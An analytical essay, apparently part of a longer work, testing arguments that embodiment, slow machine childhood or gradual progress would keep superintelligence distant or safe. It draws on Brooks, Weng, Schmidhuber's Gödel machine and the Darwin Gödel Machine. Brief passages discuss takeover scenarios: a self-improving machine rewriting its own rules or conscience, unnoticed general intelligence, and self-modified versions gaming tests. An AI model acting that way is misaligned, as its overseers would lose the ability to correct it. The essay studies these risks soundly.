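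Brooks expected reason to come easily once machines could perceive and move, but machines have developed reasoning first. By autumn 2026, AI systems without bodies had proved conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science that people had failed to settle for decades. The systems could not have copied these proofs from their training text, because nobody had written them yet.

Mathematics is admittedly the subject where a body should matter least. Its objects have no weight or smell, and a proof-checking program can test whether each step follows from the last. Ma and Narayanan would count such a checker as a source of grounding. They argue that predicting text requires no grounding, but that an agent needs it to pursue goals or learn what causes what, because it then has to act and receive a response that its own guesses cannot influence. They point to programs that became superhuman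 at chess and Go through trial and error, and to language models that improve by generating their own practice material and keeping only what passes an independent check.

Brooks discovered that ChatGPT had invented functions for him when he tried to build his program and got an error message. A coding assistant that can build the program itself gets the same message and can use that feedback to try again. Brooks grants that coding assistants have made "real progress", though he calls the field narrow and gives much of the credit to the systems that companies put around their models to constrain them.

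Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, doubts that current methods will lead to general intelligence, partly because of how models handle cause and effect. Someone who watches a barometer can learn that its needle falls before a storm without learning whether pushing the needle down would bring rain. According to Bakshi, models up to early 2026 were good at questions about which things occur together, less good at predicting the results of an intervention, and worst at working out what would have happened otherwise. Their scores also fell sharply when researchers renamed the variables. This weakness may be serious, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs a body. Bakshi lists causal reasoning and embodiment as separate requirements, and accepts that a system could reason flawlessly about interventions without ever having a body.

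To outwit people, a machine would have to reason about what they believe, and Brooks assumed in a 2014 essay that a machine without a body would not get far with this. The evidence that Bakshi reviews is mixed. GPT-4 equaled or beat people on most tests of reasoning about other minds, and it beat adults on puzzles about beliefs nested six levels deep. Other researchers reworded such questions and found that models' scores dropped substantially. GPT-4 is an old model, so neither finding is much of a guide to current ones, but even GPT-4 got further than Brooks's essay suggested it would.

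### Borrowed grounding

Defenders of embodiment have a good reply to this. Although the models had no bodies, they were trained on text by people who did and who described what they had smelled and touched. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model exploits human grounding "without possessing it". On this account, a model gives right answers where its training text contains enough accurate and consistent examples of how grounded people use the relevant words, but not reliably elsewhere.

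*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares text to a codebook that lacks the meanings of its entries. A reader can still work out which entries resemble each other and how they combine. The nearest human case is someone born blind, who learns what animals look like from what other people say. Blind people's knowledge of animals' appearance agrees with sighted people's in most respects but differs on color. This difference does not make them easier to outwit. But they have bodies and other senses, which a model trained only on text lacks.

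Borrowed grounding should fail where people have written little down. Xu and colleagues suggest this as one reason their models did poorly on movement, since people seldom describe what their torsos are doing. The improvement Wu and colleagues got from a set of written ratings fits the same explanation. If people can write down the missing knowledge, a model's makers can pay them to do it. But some of it probably can't be written down, such as how to ride a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone could teach by letter.

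The new proofs show that a model can also go beyond what its sources contain. In mathematics, a system can start from borrowed knowledge, generate new ideas and have a program test them. Whether this works outside mathematics and software depends on how easily a machine can detect its errors. Checking a proof takes little effort, but checking a claim about how a new drug affects people takes months and requires testing the drug on people, though the machine itself does not need a body.

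If the reply is correct, Brooks may still be right about meaning, but his argument no longer gives reassurance about danger. If a machine can borrow other people's experience, engineers need not repeat the slow, embodied part of the work, because people have already done it. The failure of Cyc had given Brooks reason to think otherwise. But GPT-3 learned from text that Xu and colleagues estimate at 20,000 years of human reading, and nobody had to enter it by hand.

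Another defense redefines embodiment. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) treats it as more about situated action than about having a body. This is more plausible, but a program that edits files and responds to error messages also acts in a situation. A defender who accepts that as embodiment no longer has a reason to expect that dangerous machines will require better robots.

Bakshi disagrees with Ma and Narayanan less than their conclusions suggest. Bakshi thinks a body provides mental structures that language alone cannot, but says the strong claim that a system without a body can't achieve general intelligence "goes beyond the available evidence". Ma and Narayanan accept that a feel for physical objects may require a body, but deny that intelligence requires such a feel. Their remaining disagreement is largely about what counts as intelligence. Bakshi's definition includes the ability to acquire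 skills in any domain of tasks, which presumably covers clearing a table. That is a reasonable definition of general intelligence but a poor test of danger, since a machine could fail it only because it handles objects badly.

### Connecting the words to a robot

Brooks said in 2014 that nobody was really trying to combine Baxter and Watson. Several groups have since built something very like that combination. Their vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA and pi-0 (both from 2024), are networks that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements.

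To build a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot, engineers start with a language model and add an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers like those the language model uses for words. They train the two together on text and pictures from the internet until the word "cup" and a photograph of a cup produce related numbers. Then they add an output for movement and train the system on recordings of real robots. Each recording contains the instruction, the camera images and the robot's movements, and training adjusts the network until its predicted movements are close to the recorded ones. On a real robot, the model takes in a camera image, produces a short stretch of movement, and repeats the process with a new image.

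Such a robot can connect the word "cup" to things it sees and picks up, which seems to be at least a partial answer to the symbol grounding problem. Bakshi accepts that training on real robot movements is an advance, but objects that it happens in the wrong order. A child handles cups before learning the word, whereas these robots get their concepts from text and pictures and only then learn to control a body, so "gently" has a meaning derived from the internet before the robot touches anything. Bakshi also cites the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990 and once compared an ungrounded system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. In his view, adding pictures only produces a Chinese-to-image dictionary, because the pictures are just more statistics to the machine.

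Harnad's objection applies better to a model that processes pictures than to a robot that has to close its fingers around a cup at the right moment. If the robot's estimate of the cup's position is wrong, it misses. The objection about order accurately describes how these robots differ from children, but someone would still have to show that the order affects what the robots can eventually do.

*The Missing Root* describes a more specific gap, which is that information in these models runs one way, from camera images to motor commands, with no internal loop from words to lasting representations of objects and back to words. A person who picks up a cup and finds it unexpectedly heavy can say so and plan around it. A robot without such a loop must rely on what the next image shows.

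### The dispute over hands

Robot companies hope to repeat the success of language models by collecting a lot of data on what hands do and training a network on it. Brooks describes two ways of collecting this data. In one, a person operates a robot like a puppet and repeats a 10- to 30-second task hundreds of times. In the other, which Figure and Tesla have adopted, people film themselves doing chores.

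Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who credits the puppet method with tasks that earlier methods could not manage, such as folding towels, which can bunch up in countless ways. But Holson also points out that towels suit the method well, because a robot can fold one by pinching and pulling, with no sense of touch, little force at the wrist and a precision of one to three centimeters. He has proposed a robot Olympics of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do. In one event the robot has to hang up a dress shirt that has a sleeve inside out, and in another it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand.

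Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and video records none of what they sense. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she drops a match, cannot pick it up from the table, and takes four times as long. A camera can show a robot where the match is but not how hard the robot is squeezing it, which fits Brooks's complaint in the 2026 scorecard that current training neglects forces.

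The experiment does not prove that a robot needs touch. The woman had learned to light matches when she had feeling in her fingers and then had to manage without it, whereas a robot could learn without touch from the start. She still lit the match in under half a minute, which would be good enough for many purposes.

Brooks's more ambitious argument concerns why learning from data worked so well for speech, pictures and language. In each case, he says, engineers first put the data into a suitable form, and they relied on knowledge about people to do it:

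- For speech, they used signal processing from the telephone industry, which had worked out what a listener needs to hear.
- For pictures, they built networks with a structure that imitates the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
- For language, they started from writing, which people had invented to carry words across time and distance, and cut it into roughly 50,000 standard pieces.

Nobody has developed a way to record, store and play back touch as people do with sound. Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. The usual training teaches a robot a rule for choosing its next action from what it senses now, while people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go.

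Three successes are not many to generalize from, and language is the least convincing of them, because splitting text into pieces is only modest preparation. Brooks had also expected language to require grounding, and the models did without it. His description of the robots is harder to dispute. In the scorecard, he says he has seen humanoid robots that grasp painfully slowly, run for only minutes on a battery, and have their arms controlled by a hidden person during live demonstrations. He also cites a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report in which leaders of humanoid robot companies called their field overhyped. Brooks has a stake in this, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it isn't building humanoids. He discloses this himself, and he has also sold thousands of humanoid robots.

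Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, though he adds that it may improve a great deal by then. He praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person's hand drives a robot hand mounted about ten centimeters away. Sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record what it touches, and the person feels the resistance in its joints. Brooks expects it to take years for such experiments to lead to solid laboratory demonstrations, and years more to lead to useful products. That timetable would apply to superintelligence only if a machine had to master dexterity before it could think, and the systems that proved the new theorems did so without hands.

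## Would a machine mind have to grow up slowly?

Even if a machine mind doesn't need hands, it might still need to grow up as a child does. In 1950 Turing proposed building a "child machine" and educating it, which he assumed would take about as much work as educating a human child. Juyang Weng, who built the SAIL robot, quotes this passage when he introduces his own program in *Autonomous Mental Development* (Weng, 2003).

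If skills have to build on one another in real time, the first machine to think like an adult will have spent years as something like an infant and then a schoolchild. That would rule out a sudden leap to superintelligence and give the machine's teachers years to notice and correct bad habits. These are separate reassurances, since a machine could grow up slowly and still turn out badly.

### Who drew the safety conclusion?

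The 2001 *Science* paper by Weng and colleagues contains the premises of this argument but doesn't draw the conclusion. The researchers called for a long period of development from "infancy" to "adulthood", with some human supervision, because they thought it would make robots capable. They did not present it as a way to make robots safe. In *Computational Autonomous Mental Development* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2000), the same researchers had asked American government agencies for funding. Their list of future jobs for the robots included border surveillance and watching a baby, so they apparently didn't expect the robots to be dangerous.

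In *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a Michigan State University web page on his research, Weng writes that the singularity, by which he means machines more intelligent than humans, "will never happen in a general sense without autonomous mental development". He doesn't estimate how long it would take to reach superintelligence this way, and his claim leaves open the possibility that his own research program could do it.

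Yasuo Kuniyoshi, a developmental roboticist at the University of Tokyo, comes closer to a safety claim, arguing that AI can work for people's benefit without harming them only if it has both autonomy and sociality. In Kuniyoshi's view, programming and pre-training cannot fully provide these qualities, which have to emerge through continuous development in a body. This argument makes development necessary for harmlessness because of what the machine learns, not because learning takes a long time.

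Sam Adams of IBM was also talking about the route when he told the 2007 Singularity Summit that machines would have to take the path humans took. The remark did not reassure Bailey, who asked readers to imagine an AI baby that became superintelligent with the emotional and moral stability of a teenage boy.

The case for years of correction depends on where a developmental robot gets its aims, since its designer does not know what tasks it will have to learn. In Weng's 2003 article, the robot repeatedly uses what it has just sensed and done to predict several possible next moments, such as a left turn and a right turn at a fork, and a value system picks one. The value system relies on rewards and novelty at first, and Weng expected it to develop later through an understanding of social norms.

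Upbringing therefore matters a great deal. A patient teacher could shape what the robot wants, and so could a careless one.

### Slow learners or slow research?

The early robots learned quickly. Boyd (2001), in *Self-organizing Autonomous Incremental Learner*, reported that the robot SAIL needed one lesson to travel in a straight line and ten to get around corners. To teach it a spoken command, a trainer said the words and pressed a sensor that produced the right movement. After 15 minutes, SAIL obeyed correctly 90 percent of the time. Weng told Zacks (2003), in *Teachable Robots*, that it could also name a new toy after three or four practice runs.

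The research was much slower. Weng's team had started in 1994, and the 2000 proposal asked for $70 million over five years and promised robots with a mental age of about six months, as measured by a standard test for infants. In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2023) found that projects of this kind had typically stopped short of what they call the "Toddler Barrier", at about age two.

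Brooks had taken up the developmental idea too. In 1993 his group at MIT began building Cog, a humanoid torso with a head and arms, meant to acquire its abilities step by step, as infants do. *Humanoid Robots*, by Adams, Breazeal and colleagues, described the group's humanoids as a way to explore theories of human intelligence, and acknowledged that robots in general were still far from matching their fictional counterparts. By about 2005, according to Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, Brooks was aiming for a six-year-old's dexterity and a toddler's ability to recognize objects.

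This history isn't good evidence that a machine's childhood takes a long time. If a robot stops improving at the level of a one-year-old, leaving it switched on for another 17 years won't produce an adult. Engineers have to find a better program, and how long that takes tells us little about how quickly the program will learn.

Research on children supports the idea that skills build on one another, but it suggests that the timetable can change. Smith and Breazeal (2007) describe an experiment by Amy Needham and colleagues, who put Velcro-covered "sticky mittens" on infants two to five months old. The mittens let the babies pick up toys by touching them, at an age when most cannot yet grasp. After practicing with the mittens, they explored objects more, and in more sophisticated ways, than other infants. Handling objects evidently helps a baby learn about them, as developmental researchers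 would expect. But the mittens gave the babies that help early, and engineers can change a robot's equipment far more than this.

IBM's Joshua Blue removed another source of delay by learning about itself and its surroundings in a virtual environment. Adams and his team drew on developmental psychology and neuroscience. Adams thought a learner had to balance "superstition", his word for picking up false patterns, against a readiness to forget them. That process doesn't have to run in real time. If a computer can simulate a day in an hour, the childhood goes 24 times as fast. The virtual babies Ben Goertzel wanted to release into online worlds would have grown up more slowly, but only because human players were supposed to teach them.

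### Dividing 105,000 hours

Having to learn in real time would be less of an obstacle if robots could pool what they learned. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 105,000 waking hours by the age of 18. If 1,000 robots divided that experience equally and shared what they learned, each would need only about 105 hours, which is less than four and a half days of running day and night.

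This assumes that the robots can merge their experience. Averaging the brains of robots that had grown up separately would probably produce one that worked badly, because the same connection might do a different job in each robot. Engineers avoid this problem by giving every robot the same network at the start. Each robot calculates how its latest experience should change the network, a central computer averages the changes, and all the robots receive the update.

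The calculation also holds if later stages must wait for earlier ones. Suppose childhood consists of 18 year-long stages, and none can start until the one before is complete. The robots can share the 5,840 waking hours of the first year, finish them in just under six hours, merge the results and start the second year together. All 18 stages still take a total of 105 hours.

Pooling fails only where a single learner must have its experiences one after another, because each hour builds on the last. If *s* is the share of childhood that works like this and *N* is the number of robots, then:

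hours per robot = 105,120 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

With 1,000 robots running around the clock, the results are:

| Share that robots cannot divide | Hours per robot | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 4.4 days |
| 1 percent | 1,155 | 48 days |
| 10 percent | 10,607 | 1.2 years |
| 50 percent | 52,613 | 6 years |

Adding robots hardly helps in the lower rows. With a million of them, the 10 percent case would still take about 10,500 hours. So the developmental argument holds only if a large part of childhood can't be divided among robots.

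A machine mind might have to grow up slowly because, as Weng points out, what a robot senses next depends on what it does now. But this dependence usually lasts only seconds. A robot that pushes a ball has to wait to see where it rolls, while 999 other robots can push other balls at the same time.

The ease of copying software already weakened the claim that a mind needs a body, and it is a bigger problem for this argument. The developmental researchers themselves promised in their 2000 proposal that people could download a robot's learned "brain" at any mental age and run it on millions of other computers. Weng adds on his web page that a worn-out robot's brain can move into a new body, so that a robot could have an old mind and a young body. He and his colleagues meant this as a selling point. But even if the first machine needed the full 18 years, the second would need only as long as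 it takes to copy a file. The teachers would have only that first childhood to get everything right, and any fault they missed would be in every copy.

### Reading instead of growing up

Large language models break most of Weng's rules. He held that a developing machine must learn from raw sensory signals while it acts, and must discard each observation after using it. He thought training on stored batches of data was impractical for this purpose. In the 2000 proposal, he and his colleagues wrote that a neural network that can take in only data edited by humans "does not develop its mind". But a language model spends the first and longest part of its training predicting stored text that people wrote.

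Training a language model takes months at most. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion words and pieces of words in under two months. It split the work among 2,048 chips, much as the 1,000 robots would split theirs. A single chip would have needed about 300 years.

Children need far less material. They hear fewer than 100 million words by early adolescence, and DeepSeek's model was trained on roughly 100,000 times as much. Laura Schulz, who studies early learning at MIT, attributes the difference partly to what children do. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, she says that babies choose what to look at and pursue problems of their own. A toddler might try putting clothespins on a cat, for example, without being told to. She thinks early intelligence depends on curiosity, agency and social engagement rather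 than on "absorbing big data".

But inefficient learning is not necessarily slow. If there is enough text and thousands of chips can process it in parallel, a model can need 100,000 times as much language as a child and still finish training within months.

Learning a language doesn't require all of that text either. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to training on 100 million words or fewer. On the contest's own tests, the first round's winning design beat models trained on trillions of words. Those tests cover grammar and fairly basic understanding, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn to prove theorems from as many words as a child encounters. Many entrants also tried to imitate childhood by ordering the training text from simple to difficult, but this mostly didn't help. That counts against the idea that a machine must learn in stages,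 at least when it learns from text.

Weng rejects much of the evidence from modern neural networks. In a series of papers listed on his page, he accuses the field of training many networks, keeping whichever does best on the available data, and reporting its score as if it were typical. He argues that the luckiest network will do no better than average on a new test. Selecting winners can inflate scores, but it can't explain how AI systems proved conjectures that nobody had settled before, because luck on an earlier test doesn't make a new proof valid.

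The words "in a general sense" give Weng a better defense, since no language model can do everything a child does with its hands. But as with Bakshi's definition of general intelligence, a machine that fell short only in that way could still be dangerous.

### Experience nobody has written down

The developmental argument is much stronger for physical skills, because robots have no huge store of recorded touch to learn from. If a robot used physical practice as inefficiently as language models use text, it would need 100,000 childhoods' worth, or about 10.5 billion hours. A thousand robots practicing day and night would take 1,200 years to accumulate that much, while a million would take a little over one year.

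This is only an illustration, because inefficiency in learning language may not predict how inefficiently a robot learns to move, and robots can get part of their training from simulations, pictures and text. It still shows that the size of the robot fleet could matter more than how efficiently the robots learn.

Robot fleets take time to build. In his 2026 scorecard, Brooks notes that SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches grew 38 percent a year for eight years, which he calls very fast for any complex technology. At that rate, a company with 1,000 robots would need about 21 years to reach a million. But most robots are easier to make than rocket launches are to arrange, as the Roomba's sales suggest.

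Even a million robots could not find out in a day whether a repair will last a year, or how an old person's needs will change over the next ten. A machine that had to learn such things from its own experience would have to wait as long as anyone else. But it might be able to learn them from what people have written about the many repairs and illnesses they have lived through. Waiting is unavoidable only for things that nobody has tried yet, which could include a new drug or a new kind of robot body.

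### Teachers with less time

After a language model has learned from text, its makers usually train it further on examples of good behavior and on ratings that people or other programs give its answers. This stage, called post-training, resembles SAIL's "good" and "bad" buttons because it makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

Correction starts later, and has less time, than the developmental argument implied. SAIL's trainers could start correcting it when it could barely get down a corridor. By the time post-training begins, a language model has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its makers then have weeks or months before release, rather than 18 years. They can correct later versions, but each may be more capable than the one they learned from. If they have released a model for anyone to download, they cannot recall the copies.

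In other ways, these teachers are better off than parents. They can save a model before a lesson and restore it if the lesson goes wrong. They can test identical copies in thousands of situations, including ones too dangerous for a child. They can also examine the network's internal activity, although their methods for interpreting it are still imperfect.

Weng's approach would give up that last advantage. He insists on a "closed skull", so after birth a teacher may influence the robot only through its sensors and movements, never by adjusting its brain directly. He had good engineering reasons, since he thought hand-designed representations would be too brittle for a changing world. But a teacher who obeyed the rule would have to infer the robot's aims from its behavior, as parents do with their children, and a long upbringing does not always produce a decent adult.

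Some speakers at the 2007 summit hoped to teach machines character instead of rules. J. Storrs Hall, a researcher at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, argued for something like a conscience, because a superintelligent machine with access to its own source code could change any fixed rules. It could presumably change its conscience too, so a good upbringing would have to make it want to keep the values it had learned. More years of teaching would not guarantee that.

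Copying also means that each human teacher has more machines to teach. Brooks describes a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, that turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person before going. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Brooks concluded that Waymo did not have enough people on duty to answer. Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution when the service was new, and was now updating the whole fleet to drive "more decisively" during a power cut.

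## Would progress be too gradual for a runaway?

A machine can learn quickly even if the research that produces it moves slowly. Brooks has argued since at least 2007 that AI will improve in steps, each small enough for people to adjust before the next. If he is right, the intelligence explosion Good described won't happen, because no machine will suddenly get far ahead of the people and machines around it.

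Small steps can still follow one another quickly. A system that gets 10 percent better every month never makes a leap, but it is about three times as good after a year and 31 times as good after three years. So Brooks has to show both that the steps will be small and that they will take a long time.

### From "when" to "centuries"

In September 2007 Brooks gave a keynote called "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event" at the Singularity Institute's conference in San Francisco. The institute defined the singularity as the use of technology to create an intelligence smarter than humans. Brooks did not deny that this would happen. The blogger goatchurch (2007), in *The Panasonic Professor*, quotes him pointing out that he had said "when", not "if".

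Brooks objected that people imagine the arrival of general intelligence as Hollywood does, by taking the world exactly as it is and adding one new thing. He argued that everything else would have changed too by then, including people. General intelligence might grow out of robots that look after us at home, or out of brain implants developed from the cochlear implants that already help deaf people hear. By then there might be no clear line between "us" and "them", and he thought "we will be long gone, but in a positive way".

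He made a similar case the next year in an essay for an *IEEE Spectrum* special report, *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008). He argued that machines would become more intelligent generation by generation, under the usual economic and social pressures, with no single, sudden "big bang" that brought a general intelligence to life. He strongly suspected that true artificial intelligence would not arrive before 2030. It would need to recognize objects as well as a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, handle things like a six-year-old and understand people like an eight-year-old. He wrote that getting there might take 10 years or 100.

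Brooks doubted that such machines would take over, because people would put the same technology into their own heads and bodies and so "always be a step ahead". An article by John Horgan in the same special report gives good reasons to doubt this. The only precise way to observe or influence neurons was to insert electrodes through holes drilled in the skull, which risked infection and brain damage, and nobody knew how the brain encodes memories. People would need surgery to get the kind of upgrade that a machine might simply download.

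A gradual arrival might also be hard to notice. Brooks wondered in the essay whether some kind of general intelligence already existed on Google's servers without anyone knowing. He had asked Peter Norvig, a senior researcher at the company, whether its network had shown any unexpected properties, and Norvig said it had not. But if a general intelligence could arrive unnoticed, gradual progress would not guarantee a warning.

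In Zorpette and Horgan's report, Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later studied the brain, gave a different reason to rule out a runaway. He expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, and thought it might happen quickly. But he argued that exponential growth requires exponentially more matter, energy and time, which are always limited. Hawkins must be right that the growth would stop somewhere. But he gave no reason to think it would stop near the human level, and a machine could become far more intelligent than us before it ran short of any of these resources.

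By November 2014, Brooks had changed his estimate from "10 years or 100" to "most likely, centuries". He wrote in his Robohub essay that if we were "spectacularly lucky", AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. The essay cites a study that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of 95 forecasts, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They found no difference between experts' forecasts and other people's. Both groups tended to predict that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, whenever they made the forecast. Brooks concluded that no one knows and that "they just guess".

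If no one knows how long human-level AI will take, then Brooks did not know it would take centuries. The 95 forecasts show that people have often expected it too soon, but they are not evidence for any particular later date. Uncertainty is also less comforting than his conclusion, since someone who thought human-level AI equally likely to arrive in any of the next 300 years would still give it a 10 percent chance of arriving within 30. Brooks called worrying about evil AI an "immense waste of time", which is hard to justify at those odds.

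### The iPod that was to hold every movie

In his 2017 essay on seven mistakes people make in predicting AI, Brooks diagnosed "a severe case of 'exponentialism'", the habit of assuming that anything that has been doubling will go on doubling. He had once reasoned this way himself. His column for MIT Technology Review, *The Other Exponentials* (2004), observed that $400 bought an iPod with 10 gigabytes of storage in 2003 and one with 20 gigabytes by early 2004. At the 2007 conference he turned this into a formula, which Lamis (2007) reported in *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*:

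gigabytes for $400 = 10 × 2^(year − 2003)

On this basis Brooks forecast that an iPod would hold the contents of the Library of Congress by 2013 and every movie ever made by 2020. He applied the same reasoning to robots. In 1978 a robot cart took six hours to steer itself 20 meters. In 2005 Stanford's driverless car, Stanley, finished a 132-mile desert race in not much more time, so the distance a robot could drive itself in roughly that time had doubled about every two years.

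The formula gives about 160,000 gigabytes for 2017, but the largest iPod on sale that year had 128. Storage had doubled exactly as the formula predicted from 2003 to 2007. Growth then collapsed because customers had no use for more storage once an iPod could hold any reasonable person's music collection.

Brooks concluded from this that an exponential trend can end when it reaches a physical limit, as the shrinking of chip components was starting to do, or when customers stop wanting more. Sometimes the trend was never exponential, and he thought this was true of AI. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, had succeeded suddenly after thirty years of work, and no one had predicted it. There might be more breakthroughs like it, but no law determined how often they would come.

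This is a good answer to anyone who forecasts superintelligence by extending a trend. Good's argument depends instead on a machine that can do AI research, and Brooks had a separate reply to that. He wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a new student could after a month of a first programming class. That was a sensible measure of how far machines were from rewriting themselves. Language models have since easily passed that level, and now write and debug programs far longer than a page.

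Brooks also expected plenty of warning. He thought that long before anyone built a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of us, there would be less intelligent machines that were quite annoying, then "really grumpy machines", then belligerent ones. People would adjust both the machines and the world along the way. This requires each machine to show its faults openly while it is still too weak to do much harm, and its makers to have enough time to correct them before building the next. How much time they have depends on how fast AI improves.

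### Scoring the predictions of 2018

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. The last column below is based on his January 2026 scorecard and his summer 2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

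| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo was in five in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Brooks counts this as correct already |
| Electric cars make up 30 percent of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Less than 8.5 percent in 2025 |
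| A major city bans human drivers from a sizable area | Between 2027 and 2031 | No city is known to be planning it, except perhaps Singapore |
| A robot gives old people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot carries packages from a van to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
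| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational program that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | Demonstration not before 2023, in use by 2025 | Half met, according to Brooks |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

The predictions about robots and deployment have held up well. Many readers in 2018 thought Brooks was very pessimistic, and he now says he was a little too optimistic. He argued partly that machines in public places have to deal with people as they are. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, he ridiculed the idea that the public should learn to behave predictably around driverless cars, and remarked that if we could change everyone's behavior, we could eliminate road deaths today.

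A "no earlier than" prediction carries little risk for a pessimist, though, because it comes true even if the event never happens. Brooks did worse when he also set a latest date, as in his prediction of a ban on human drivers, which he now says is "in grave danger". The growth in Falcon 9 launches surprised him too, so even complicated hardware can sometimes spread faster than he expects.

Brooks's predictions about driverless taxis are harder to score than his reviews suggest. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let riders choose any pickup and drop-off point before 2032. Waymo's app has already offered to take him to his own house in San Francisco, although the car left him somewhere else. He considers the prediction still open and argues that Waymo's cars are not truly driverless because people can intervene remotely. Yet he counted Waymo's service when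 he scored his prediction about 50 cities. By that looser standard, his 2032 prediction has come close to failing and may already have failed. His summer review also gives his predicted date for the first driverless taxi service as no earlier than 2021, but his original list says 2022, so the original is the better source for checking his record.

Brooks did less well on AI itself. In the 2026 scorecard, he answers "No and yes" to whether he saw language models coming. He had predicted that something big and new would appear in AI no earlier than 2023, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. ChatGPT became the big new thing in 2023, and *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper behind its design, had come out in June 2017. But Brooks had no idea the new thing would be language models, and he admits he was lucky with the date. At the start of 2023, with ChatGPT already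 public, he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules.

Even the "yes" is generous, because he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and by his own account language models are deep networks with many more layers. He had also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Such stories may well have appeared, but deep learning was about to have its greatest success.

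Brooks's most important mistake, which is not on the list, was to expect AI systems to stay much narrower than they did. In his AI predictions, he wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly be able to do all sorts of things that humans can do, and that there would be "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning separate systems for separate tasks. Five years later, people were using the same model to translate, write essays and fix computer programs, though Brooks could reply that these models are still not general, since none can clear a table.

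His record is good evidence about how slowly robots reach people's homes. But it provides very little evidence about Good's argument, because none of his dated predictions is about when a machine will match experts at mathematics, programming or AI research.

### A program that proves its own improvements

While Brooks was arguing that machines were nowhere near rewriting themselves, Schmidhuber had already designed one that would. He described it in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how a mathematical statement can refer to itself. A Gödel machine can change any part of its own program, but only after it has proved that the change will be useful. It works like this:

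1. The programmer gives the machine a starting program for its task and a precise goal, such as collecting as much reward as possible over its remaining life.
2. The programmer also supplies a set of axioms, or starting assumptions. They describe the machine's hardware, the reward it can expect from its surroundings, and its entire program, including the part that searches for proofs.
3. The machine divides its time between the task and a systematic search through possible proofs.
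4. The search is for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would bring more expected reward than leaving the program alone and continuing to search.
5. When the machine finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite. The new program may include a different way of searching for proofs, so the machine can also improve its ability to improve.

Suppose a machine earns one point per second and has 1,000 seconds left. A rewrite would take 100 seconds to install and then double its earnings. The machine would earn 900 × 2 = 1,800 points with the rewrite, against 1,000 without it. With only 150 seconds left, it would earn 50 × 2 = 100 points with the rewrite and 150 without it, so it should not install it. The real comparison is harder because it must also account for any better rewrite the machine might find by waiting. That is why Schmidhuber could say that every change the machine makes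 is the best available, provided the axioms are true.

The guarantee is useful only if the machine finds a proof, and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If there were ten options at each step, there would be 10^20 possible proofs of 20 steps. A computer that checked a billion every second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Proofs about a whole program and everything it might encounter would be far longer.

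AI systems have since become much better at finding proofs without trying every possibility, as their new results in mathematics show. But for most useful rewrites, there may be no proof to find. An engineer with an idea for training a better language model has to try it, because nobody has axioms from which to deduce how a network will turn out after training on a large part of the internet. In his 2017 essay, Brooks similarly rejected the hope of proving that AI systems share our goals. He wrote that large teams working for years cannot prove that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers. Gödel also showed that some true statements have no proof, so a Gödel machine would never make some good rewrites.

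Schmidhuber expected rapid self-improvement within decades, but his design for a self-improving program, the Gödel machine, doesn't support that timescale. A Gödel machine changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial, and it might run for a very long time without finding such a proof.

Later researchers dropped the proofs. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues let a coding program edit its own code, tested each new version on programming problems, and kept a collection of versions to build on. Its score on a standard set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. The program improved its tools and working methods, but the language model it relied on for most of its reasoning stayed the same. Testing is less safe than proof, since a version can score well on the tests and be worse at other tasks.

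### Is AI speeding up AI research?

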